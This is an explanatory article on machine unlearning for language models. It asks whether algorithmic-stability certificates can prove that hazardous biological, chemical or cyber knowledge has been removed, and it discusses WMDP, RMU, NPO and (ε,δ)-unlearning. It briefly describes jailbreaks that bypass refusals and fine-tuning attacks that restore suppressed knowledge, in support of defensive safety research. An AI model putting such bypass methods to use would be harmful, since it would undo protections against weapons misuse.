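# Can algorithmic stability certify that a language model has unlearned hazardous knowledge?

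## Background: unlearning, hazardous knowledge and algorithmic stability

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affect it. Researchers first wanted it for privacy, because when a company deletes a person's records at their request, a model trained on those records still carries traces of them. Developers of large language models now also want it for removing hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The two uses share many methods, but it is less clear whether they share a standard of success.

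Algorithmic stability, an older idea from learning theory, means that a training procedure's result changes little when a little of its data changes. Because stability comes with mathematical bounds, it can support proofs that a model has forgotten particular data. Such proofs appeal to anyone who needs assurance that a model has lost hazardous knowledge.

### Why remove knowledge instead of training a refusal

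Language models learn from web-scale text, some of which could help people cause harm. The main safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this is insufficient, because the model still has the knowledge and an attacker can get it with a prompt that bypasses the refusal (a jailbreak). They thought that filtering out dangerous text before training was also insufficient, because an attacker could restore the information by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. They proposed removing the knowledge after training, just before deployment, so that a jailbreak would not reveal it.

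This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor requests, filter answers and close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer, where the user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Any remaining protection has to be in the parameters. But a user who can train away a refusal can also try to train the knowledge back in. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning limits misuse of an open model "out of the box" but does not address relearning, and their method was for providers who keep the parameters private. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), says that unlearning must achieve true forgetting when adversaries may have access to the model, and that "no current method reliably provides" it.

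The phrase "true forgetting" implies a distinction between removing knowledge and suppressing it, which the word "unlearning" tends to blur. A model whose knowledge is suppressed still holds it but does not show it. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an unlearning system that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The system turns the unwanted data into written refusal rules and applies them as a filter or in the model's standing instructions. It refused more than 93% of test questions on hazardous subjects, which may be enough for a hosted service, but someone who had downloaded the model would run it without the rules.

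Removing hazardous knowledge also makes a model less useful for legitimate work, because much scientific knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that developers keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### From deletion requests to dangerous subjects

The idea of unlearning goes back to Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their first reason for it was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October 2014, but deleting a record does not change the models already trained on it. Their second reason was security, because an attacker who plants bad examples in a malware detector's training data weakens the detector until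 its operator removes them. They also gave an everyday example, in which a member of their laboratory lent a friend his laptop and the friend searched for a television quiz show. News of the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he had deleted the search.

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted record solves the problem, but it is slow. Cao and Yang avoided it by restructuring the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. A simple malware detector of the kind they studied needs only counts, such as how many programs were malicious and how many of those contained a given feature. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives exactly the model that retraining would have given. For one such detector, this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day.

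They judged success by "completeness", the share of inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. If a system retrained without the record would still make some mistake or reproduce some fact, a completely unlearned system will too.

Later work kept that standard and named its parts. The *forget set* is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. Unlearning is judged against the *reference model*, the model that training without the forget set would have produced. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses this term for the model before unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest version of the standard, exact unlearning. Because training involves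 chance, the same data can lead to different models, so training yields a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as the reference model, and agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Weaker standards such as (ε, δ)-unlearning require only that the two distributions be nearly indistinguishable.

Pan and Wang list privacy law, copyright disputes and hazardous knowledge as reasons to unlearn, but the vocabulary of unlearning fits hazardous knowledge badly. A deletion request names the records to remove, whereas nobody can list the documents from which a language model learned virology. Xu and colleagues note that a capability may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set may omit some of the data that contributed to it. Li and colleagues assembled their forget set from biomedical papers indexed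 in PubMed and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, which they treated as samples from a whole area of knowledge they wanted to remove. They worked on models that other organisations had trained, and judged the outcome by test scores, without a reference model for comparison.

### The WMDP benchmark

The scores came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in the same paper. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four answer options, so guessing at random scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

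The benchmark is a proxy, because a public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, adjacent to or a component of hazardous information. Li and colleagues removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and used the 122 biology questions withheld this way as a private check. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that scores on the proxy reflect hazardous knowledge, but it comes from one model and one subject.

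Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score might still be harmless because it might be unable to combine the facts into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP remains in use, and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats the benchmark's three subjects as separate targets for unlearning.

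### How the common methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model on two objectives at once, one that spoils its performance on the forget set and one that protects its performance on the retain set or some stand-in for it. The simplest way to do the spoiling is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text; gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, in the hope of running the training backwards. Zhang and colleagues found that, used alone, it soon wrecks the model. The loss has no upper limit, and the push on an example stays as strong after the model has forgotten it as before, so the model keeps drifting until it produces gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse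 ones. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which can fall for ever. NPO minimises

(2/b) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^b)

where b is a positive constant. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and the push on an example fades as p shrinks. As b approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

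RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, changes the model's internal representations. Each layer of a language model turns text into a vector of numbers called activations. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces activations close to a scaled-up random vector that stays fixed during training. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, close to their original values. The changed activations make it harder for later layers to extract useful information from hazardous text.

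Li and colleagues reported the following accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a large advance in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, three earlier methods had left biology accuracy at 43.8% or higher while lowering MMLU by between 7 and 17 points. Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automatic search for jailbreaks succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they ran it on only one question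 from each subject. RMU also impaired knowledge it was meant to preserve, sharply lowering scores on MMLU's virology and computer security sections. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, because RMU had altered only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that scores lower than RMU on both WMDP subjects and slightly higher on MMLU. It also finds that gradient ascent gets close to chance only by substantially reducing the model's general ability. Low scores may not last under further training, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that plain NPO is highly vulnerable to relearning.

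### Algorithmic stability

None of these scores is a proof. Algorithmic stability might supply one, although the theory was originally meant to bound generalisation error, the average loss of a learned model on new examples. Nobody can compute this error directly because the distribution the examples come from is unknown. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) argues that if removing any one training example hardly changes what an algorithm learns, then the algorithm cannot depend much on the particular examples in its sample, so its error on the training data should be a fair guide to its error on new examples.

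Let S be a training set of m examples and S∖i the same set without its i-th example. Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A learns from S, and ℓ(A(S), z) for that model's loss on an example z. The algorithm has *uniform stability* β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z.

This is a worst-case condition: it has to hold for the oddest training set and the most influential example in it. If one swaps an example for another instead of removing it, the loss can move by at most 2β, because a swap is a removal followed by an addition. From this Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, if the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

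generalisation error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/10,000, the bound limits the excess of generalisation error over training error to about 0.06. With β = 0.01 it allows an excess of nearly 5, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. So β has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that it does for several methods that penalise complicated solutions, and that a heavier penalty gives more stability. Algorithms that only minimise training error are not stable in this sense. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definitions covered only deterministic algorithms, but other researchers later extended the theory to randomised ones.

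The mean of 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1, is a simple example of algorithmic stability. Changing one number moves the sum by at most 1, so the mean moves by at most 0.001. Removing a number has the same limit, because if x is the removed number and a is the mean of the other 999, the original mean differs from a by (x − a)/1,000. We can know this limit without looking at the numbers. The limit grows as more of the data change, and replacing 300 of the numbers could move the mean by 0.3.

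The example also suggests why people interested in deletion took up stability. Anyone who kept the sum can subtract x and divide by 999 to get the exact mean without x, which is Cao and Yang's method on a small scale. Even without this correction, the old mean is within 0.001 of the new one. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) builds unlearning algorithms on a version of this idea called total variation (TV) stability, which limits how much the probability of any outcome can change when one training example changes.

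### Differential privacy

A small change can still reveal a secret value. Suppose the mean is 0.5127 with x and 0.5131 without it. The difference is well inside the limit, yet anyone who knows the other 999 numbers can work out that x is about 0.113.

Differential privacy is a stronger form of stability that rules this out. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set E of possible outcomes,

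P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, nobody who sees the outcome can tell with much confidence whether the record was included. The publisher can achieve this for the mean by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, typically about 0.01 in size. No outcome is then more than about 1.105 times as likely with x as without it, or vice versa, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 for this comparison.

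Uniform stability limits changes only in the loss, while differential privacy limits changes in the distribution of anything computed from the output, including the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and M, differential privacy lets its expected value shift by at most M(e^ε − 1 + δ). Differential privacy therefore implies uniform stability, but the converse is false, because the mean computed without noise is uniformly stable but not differentially private.

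Differential privacy is not itself an unlearning method. Xu and colleagues note that it bounds the influence of training data under its assumptions but does not carry out later requests to remove designated information. Cao and Yang objected that it gives up too much usefulness by protecting every record equally, when a user wants the system to forget one thing.

Results in the two traditions have the same form. A *certificate* of unlearning is a proved bound, under stated assumptions, on how far an unlearned model can differ from its reference model. The worry about hazardous knowledge, however, is about what a person could do with the unlearned model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that the field cannot yet certify true removal for any deployed method. What would a certificate have to establish before one could say that hazardous knowledge is gone?

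## The case that stability can certify deletion

Those who think stability can certify unlearning require that training without the forget set would have been just as likely to produce the model. No examination of the model could then show that it was ever trained on the data. Retraining from scratch without the forget set trivially meets this condition. Ullah and colleagues proved that a developer can also meet it while retraining only occasionally. Their proof relies mainly on one idea from probability theory.

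### Keeping the old model most of the time

Let P be the distribution of models that training on all the data produces, and Q the distribution that training without one particular record produces. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all sets E of possible models.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. A training algorithm is *ρ-TV-stable* if the distributions of models it produces from any two data sets that differ by one record are at most ρ apart. With ρ = 0.1, adding or removing a record cannot change the probability that the trained model has a given property by more than ten percentage points.

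When a deletion request arrives, the developer has a model drawn from P and needs one drawn from Q. Where the two distributions overlap, the developer can keep the existing model. For example, if training can produce only three models, X, Y and Z, their probabilities might be 50%, 30% and 20% with the record present and 40%, 30% and 30% with it absent. The total variation distance is then 0.1. A developer who has Y or Z keeps it, while one who has X keeps it 80% of the time and switches to Z the other 20%. The final model is X in 40% of cases, Y in 30% and Z in 30%, which matches Q exactly, even though the developer changes the model in only 10% of cases.

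A rule that pairs draws from P with draws from Q in this way is called a *coupling*, and a *maximal coupling* changes the model as rarely as possible. In general, it keeps a model w with probability min(1, q(w)/p(w)), where p and q are the probabilities (or densities) of w under P and Q. The chance of keeping the model is then 1 − TV(P, Q), which is at least 1 − ρ for a ρ-TV-stable algorithm. Otherwise the developer retrains, but the retraining must supply only the outcomes that are still missing. If the developer in the example had retrained in the ordinary way instead of switching to Z, X would have come up 44% of the time, which is too often. Done properly, the procedure produces models with distribution exactly Q, so it is exact unlearning.

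Leaving a model alone can count as deletion, as the simpler of Ullah and colleagues' two algorithms shows. It trains by gradient descent on small random batches of records and saves a log of the batches. To delete a record, the developer looks it up in the log. If no batch contained it, the model stays unchanged, because the record never influenced it and random batches that miss a record have the same distribution as batches drawn from the other records. If some batch did contain it, the developer removes the record and resumes training from the first step that used it. With a million records, batches of 100 and 1,000 steps, a given record takes part in just under 10% of runs, so ρ is about 0.1.

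Their other algorithm adds Gaussian noise at every step, and it sometimes lets the developer keep a model that the record did influence. For each batch that held the record, the unlearning procedure substitutes a random record, recomputes the gradient and computes how probable the saved noisy step would have been under the new gradient, relative to the old one. A random draw then decides whether the step stands, as it did for model X. At the first step that fails, the procedure reflects the step about the midpoint of the two gradients, which supplies the missing outcomes, and retrains from there. The check takes little compute because few batches held the record. However, over T steps this step-by-step coupling can trigger retraining about √T times as often as the best possible coupling would, and Ullah and colleagues left a better one to future work.

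Other researchers have since extended the framework. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) applies TV stability to training spread across many data holders, and *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to systems that learn by interacting with one user after another.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Ullah and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the loss on each record is convex, smooth and Lipschitz. Convex means bowl-shaped, so that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Smooth means that the gradient changes gradually, and Lipschitz means that no single record can produce a gradient above a fixed size. Let n be the number of records and d the number of parameters. For any ρ of at least 1/n, there is a training algorithm, with a matching unlearning algorithm, that unlearns exactly after every request in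 a stream of deletions and insertions. On average it spends about a fraction ρ of what retraining after every request would cost. Its expected training error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

min{ 1/√(ρn), (√d/(ρn))^(4/5) }.

The developer therefore gives up some accuracy to make deletion take less computation. With a million records, the first term is 0.001 at ρ = 1 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.01, so retraining for only one request in a hundred makes the bound on the error ten times larger. The batch algorithm's bound grows because it can draw only 10,000 examples in all of training if ρ is to stay at 0.01, and it learns about as much as it would from a dataset of that size. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because Ullah and colleagues proved that for every ρ-TV-stable algorithm there is a problem on which its excess error is at least of order 1/(ρn). An algorithm with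 ρ below 1/n therefore cannot give a useful guarantee. There is still a gap between this lower bound and what their algorithms achieve.

A language model's training loss is not convex, but the procedure needs convexity only for its accuracy bound. Unlearning is exact as long as the training loss is a sum over records, and the Lipschitz condition limits how often retraining happens. Developers can impose that condition by clipping large gradients, which is already common practice. The procedure therefore unlearns exactly for deep neural networks too, although nobody can guarantee in advance how accurate the model will be or, without clipping, that it won't need retraining for every deletion.

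A more demanding requirement is that the developer trained the model with the right algorithm from the start and saved the logs. A better proof cannot remove this requirement. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) shows that an unlearning method that ignores how the model was trained, with a proof valid for every training algorithm, could do no better than retraining. Such a method would make no real use of the trained model. A certificate therefore has to cover the training procedure and the unlearning procedure together. RMU and NPO, which developers apply to existing models, come with no such proof.

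### From identical to nearly identical

The probabilistic view of deletion began with Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, a medical database, saying that researchers could no longer use the data of some participants who had withdrawn. Ginart and colleagues counted a record as deleted if the resulting model had the same probability distribution as one retrained without that record. They applied this definition to k-means clustering, which sorts data into k groups around central points. One of their algorithms rounds each centre to a randomly placed grid. Removing one record from a large group rarely moves the centre far enough to change its rounded position, so most deletions require no recomputation. Over six data sets, their two algorithms handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than the standard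 method. Ullah and colleagues later showed that the rounding method is a special case of TV stability.

In an appendix, Ginart and colleagues relaxed equality to a limit on the ratio of probabilities, and their successors turned this into the definition now in general use. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the reference model, both of them random. An algorithm achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set E of possible models,

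P[U ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[R ∈ E] + δ and P[R ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[U ∈ E] + δ.

The inequalities have the same form as those of differential privacy, but they compare a model that has deleted the forget set with one trained without it. When ε = δ = 0, they require exact unlearning. When only ε is 0, they bound the total variation distance between the two models' distributions by δ.

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and let E be the set of models that pass some test of hazardous knowledge. If the reference model passes in 1% of training runs, the unlearned model passes in at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%, and by the second inequality in at least about 0.37%. For more common outcomes the bound is loose in absolute terms, so a pass rate of 50% could become 82%. For very rare outcomes, δ makes up most of the bound. An outcome with a probability of one in a million under the reference could have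 a probability of 13 in a million after unlearning, and ten of those come from δ. Protecting against a rare disaster therefore requires a δ well below the disaster's probability.

Definitions differ in the reference they compare the unlearned model with. Ginart and colleagues used the output of ordinary training on the retain set. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, used what the unlearning algorithm would return if given a model trained on the retain set and an empty deletion request. With this reference, a developer need not add noise during training to prepare for deletions that may never be requested. Other definitions, including the one in *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026), require only that some suitable retraining algorithm exist. Under all of these definitions, "certified" refers to closeness to the reference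 distribution and "not to passing a particular empirical audit", as *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) puts it.

### A correction, then noise

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, showed how to reach such a guarantee in practice for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training finds the weights w* at which the total loss is lowest, where the gradients of all the records balance. Removing a record upsets the balance. Let Δ be the gradient that the record contributed, including its share of the penalty on large weights, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. One step of Newton's method gives the corrected weights:

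w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

The step assumes that the loss is quadratic, which is true in least-squares regression, so there the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. In logistic regression the step misses slightly and leaves a gradient u, which would be zero at the true minimum. Guo and colleagues proved that if no record is longer than 1, the length of u is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

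Imperfect deletion can still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues described a regression in which only one record could have made a certain weight nonzero. If unlearning shrinks that weight to almost nothing, anyone who inspects it can still tell that the record was there. They therefore used noise to hide the error. During training, the developer adds a random term b·w to the loss and keeps the vector b secret. After the correction, the weights exactly minimise the loss on the remaining data with noise vector b − u instead of b. An observer cannot distinguish an imperfect deletion with noise b from a model that never saw the record and had noise b − u, provided that the two vectors are about equally probable. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise achieves this if its standard deviation is about 4.9 times the bound on the length of u.

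The noise can cover only a limited number of deletions, because the developer fixes it before the first one and the leftover gradients can add up. After 100 separate deletions, the worst-case total is 100 times as large as after one. Size is also a difficulty. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step is not enough in high dimensions.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, replaced the Newton step with a few steps of gradient descent from the current model, then added Gaussian noise to the published version. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the work per deletion does not grow with the number of earlier requests. They also distinguished guarantees that cover only the published model from stronger ones that cover everything the developer keeps. The weaker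 guarantee allows faster algorithms, which store a private, noise-free copy of the model, but it does not protect against someone who breaks into the developer's servers. Ullah and colleagues' algorithms meet the stronger standard because they give the whole saved state the distribution it would have had without the deleted record.

### How many records, and at what cost

Sekhari and colleagues defined *deletion capacity* as the largest number of training records that a procedure can delete, even if an adversary picks them, while keeping the expected loss on new examples within 0.01 of the best possible.

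This measure separates unlearning from differential privacy. A sufficiently private training algorithm already satisfies the definition of unlearning, so the developer can answer a deletion request by doing nothing. But such an algorithm must add enough noise during training to hide any possible forget set, which limits its capacity to about n/√d. An unlearning algorithm is given the records it must remove. When it removes m records, Sekhari and colleagues' version of the Newton step lands within about (m/n)² of the retrained weights, so it needs less noise and its capacity is at least about n/d^(1/4). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions instead of 10,000. The developer must store the Hessian and still have the records when deleting them. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses the same definition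 of unlearning and the same notion of capacity.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, came close to settling the question of accuracy for such losses. After the removal of up to m of n records, the lowest excess error on new data that any (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm can guarantee is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

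up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The first term is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample, and the second is the price of deletion. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.998, and setting it to 1 gives the error of plain retraining. So at any ε that means much, unlearning can save computation, but it cannot produce a more accurate model than retraining would.

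When ε is far larger than d, unlearning can be more accurate, but Regehr and colleagues achieved this with an algorithm that almost always returns a model close to the one trained on *all* the data, including the forget set. The algorithm still satisfies the definition because the reference procedure has a tiny chance of returning a model in the same region, and e^ε is large enough to make up the difference between the two probabilities. A developer could truthfully call that model certified, so anyone who reads a certificate should check ε first.

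### Why further training does not undo the guarantee

The best argument for certificates is that they also cover whatever anyone does to the model afterwards. Let f be any procedure that takes a model and produces a result. Then

P[f(U) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[f(R) ∈ E] + δ

for every set E of possible results. The proof takes two sentences. The result f(U) falls in E exactly when U is one of the models that f sends into E, and the definition already covers that set of models. If f makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each choice and therefore for the average. Theorists call this the post-processing property and rely on it routinely.

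The procedure f could be a search for jailbreaks, a classifier trained on the model's activations, or a month of fine-tuning on biology papers. It could also be an attack that nobody has invented yet, using any amount of computing power. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model on documents of their choice and then attempts a dangerous task. If this succeeds 1% of the time starting from the reference model, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 it succeeds at most about 2.7% of the time starting from the unlearned model. This is true even if the attacker has a copy of the forget set, because the definition holds for each fixed data set, so f can use those documents. Such an attacker may well teach the knowledge back to the model, but would gain little from the model having once learned it.

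Low test scores, such as RMU's, cannot show whether a method has removed knowledge or only obscured it. A certificate with small ε and δ rules out that kind of suppression. If the unlearned model still held something that the reference model lacked, a procedure that brought it out would succeed far more often on the unlearned model than the inequality allows. The lower bound of Regehr and colleagues depends on the same constraint. They imagined data sets in which a few records carry all the information about the right answer, and a forget set that contains all of those records. The remaining data are the same in every case, so an algorithm with a small ε has to give nearly the same output whatever the right answer was.

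The property is also useful for building unlearning methods. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) treats each step of noisy fine-tuning on the retain set as random post-processing that strengthens the guarantee a little. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) applies the protection to the data before training, so every model trained on that data inherits it, including models the developer later fine-tunes on retained records.

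### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees are relative to the reference model. If the reference model can generate instructions for something dangerous, the unlearned model may be able to as well, even when the certificate is sound. The bounds also weaken as the forget set grows. In Ullah and colleagues' batch algorithm, for instance, the chance that k requests trigger retraining can be as high as 2kρ.

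The guarantee also concerns probabilities over runs, whereas a developer releases one model. If 1% of reference runs would produce a model with some dangerous ability, then up to 2.7% of unlearning runs may do so, and the developer cannot tell from the certificate whether this run was one of them. The theorem covers a single run without selection, so it does not apply if a developer makes several unlearned models and publishes the most capable.

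Whether a certificate is valid also depends on how the developer chooses the forget set. Ginart and colleagues' basic definition assumes that the choice does not depend on the trained model. They gave a separate "robust" definition for requests from someone who has seen the model, and pointed out that one of their two clustering algorithms fails it because an adversary could pick deletions that skew the outcome. A developer who tests a model, finds that it contains too much knowledge of virology and then assembles a forget set is also choosing with knowledge of the model, even without being an adversary, so the certificate would have to meet the robust definition.

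Finally, the guarantee does not cover someone who also has the earlier model. For example, anyone who kept the old mean of 1,000 numbers can compare it with the mean after an exact deletion and work out which number was removed. Neel and colleagues warned that standard deletion guarantees do not limit what an observer can learn from the two models together. Their own published models do limit what can be learned this way, because the pair of outputs before and after a deletion is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. If a model is open-weight, anyone who downloaded the earlier version can simply keep using it.

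### The objection from slightly altered inputs

In January 2026, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues at JPMorganChase argued in *The Unseen Threat* that certificates miss some retained knowledge even by their own standard. They trained image classifiers, unlearned some of the training images, and then altered those images too slightly for a person to notice. An unlearned model sometimes still recognised an altered image when a retrained model did not. They called this *residual knowledge* and measured it by dividing the unlearned model's rate of correct answers on altered copies of a forgotten image by the retrained model's rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it. They concluded that formal guarantees "do not naturally extend" to altered inputs, and that the two models will inevitably disagree when the inputs have many dimensions.

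This conflicts with the guarantee much less than it seems to. Altering an image and showing it to a model is post-processing, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that indistinguishability survives any post-processing. They argue that it can degrade once one looks at particular models drawn from the two distributions. But the probability they give for this is 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their theorem on inevitable disagreement does not guarantee a higher probability, and it assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

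The measurement also compares only one unlearned model with one retrained model. Two models retrained from scratch with different random seeds would also disagree about some altered images. Exact unlearning, where ε = δ = 0, makes the distributions of models identical, but two models drawn from the same distribution can still differ. Hsu and colleagues treat such models as identical. The unlearned models' advantage would count against a certificate only if it persisted over many runs of both procedures and exceeded the factor e^ε that the certificate allows.

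The experiments are more informative about methods that have no certificate. Hsu and colleagues tested eight existing methods on the full CIFAR-10 set. They list only one, noisy gradient descent, as having a formal guarantee, and they note that the assumptions behind such guarantees may not hold for complex models. For the other seven, the usual evidence of success is that the unlearned model scores about as well as a retrained one on the original forgotten images. Residual knowledge shows that two models can match on those images and still differ on images that look the same to a person. This matters to an auditor who has only test scores, because a finite list of test inputs will always leave out their near neighbours.

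## The case that deleting data is not removing knowledge

Getting from a deletion certificate to the claim that hazardous knowledge is gone takes an argument with two premises:

1. The unlearned model is close to the reference model.
2. The reference model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

If the unlearned model is close to the reference model, and the reference model lacks the hazardous knowledge, then the unlearned model lacks it too, within the margin that ε and δ allow. Stability theory can establish that the models are close, but not what the reference model lacks, because its theorems hold whatever the forget set contains.

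### When the reference model has the knowledge

Suppose that training without the forget set still produces a model with the hazardous knowledge in 90% of runs, and that the (ε, δ) inequality holds with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The upper limit on the unlearned model's chance of having the knowledge is then 2.718 × 90%, which is more than 100% and so doesn't constrain it. The inequality also applies to models that lack the knowledge. They make up 10% of runs without the forget set, so they make up between 3.7% and 27.2% of unlearning runs. The unlearned model therefore has the knowledge in 73% to 96% of runs.

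A stricter certificate does not help, because it only guarantees a closer match to a reference model that is itself dangerous. With ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 89% and 91%, and exact unlearning gives exactly 90%.

The definition also excludes methods that would make the model safer. If some method cut the 90% to 1%, it would break the inequality, because the reference model would have the knowledge far more often than the unlearned one. RMU brought scores on WMDP close to chance, but it could not be certified against a reference model that still answers the questions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept this consequence. They write that if the information is also in the retained data, a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should both be able to answer. In their view, a developer who still wants the model not to answer is setting a policy, which is a different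 task from unlearning.

### Data, knowledge and capabilities

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue at length that deleting data is not the same as removing knowledge. They distinguish the "targeted removal" of training data's effect on a model from the "targeted suppression" of content in its outputs. Removal in their sense covers only discrete pieces of data that a developer can find in the training set and leave out, so it is narrower than removing knowledge. It cannot be applied to what they call latent information, the patterns a model learns across many examples. Retraining without the unwanted data is often called the "gold standard" of unlearning, a phrase they keep in quotation marks throughout.

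Their best example is a real image generator, CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set has no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model draws an easily recognisable version of him. CommonCanvas is in effect a perfect reference model for the deletion of Disney's pictures, yet it still has the concept of Mickey Mouse.

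*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing data from controlling capabilities. It ranks the targets of unlearning by how hard they are to trace to training examples. From easiest to hardest, they are single data points, knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge whose danger depends on who is using it, and capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge with general skills such as reasoning. Barez and colleagues think privacy is the most promising use of unlearning because its targets are identifiable records. For safety, they define forgetting as no longer showing or retaining the knowledge in the forget set. This definition doesn't involve a reference model, so a model could match its reference exactly and still not meet it.

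Researchers who prove unlearning certificates do not dispute the distinction between deleting data and removing knowledge. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* describes its own subject as "data point unlearning" and the removal of topics from language models as "concept unlearning", a separate line of research.

In two papers from 2026, researchers agree that "unlearning" now refers to two tasks but disagree about which task should keep the name. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified data set, and they class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling deletion "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

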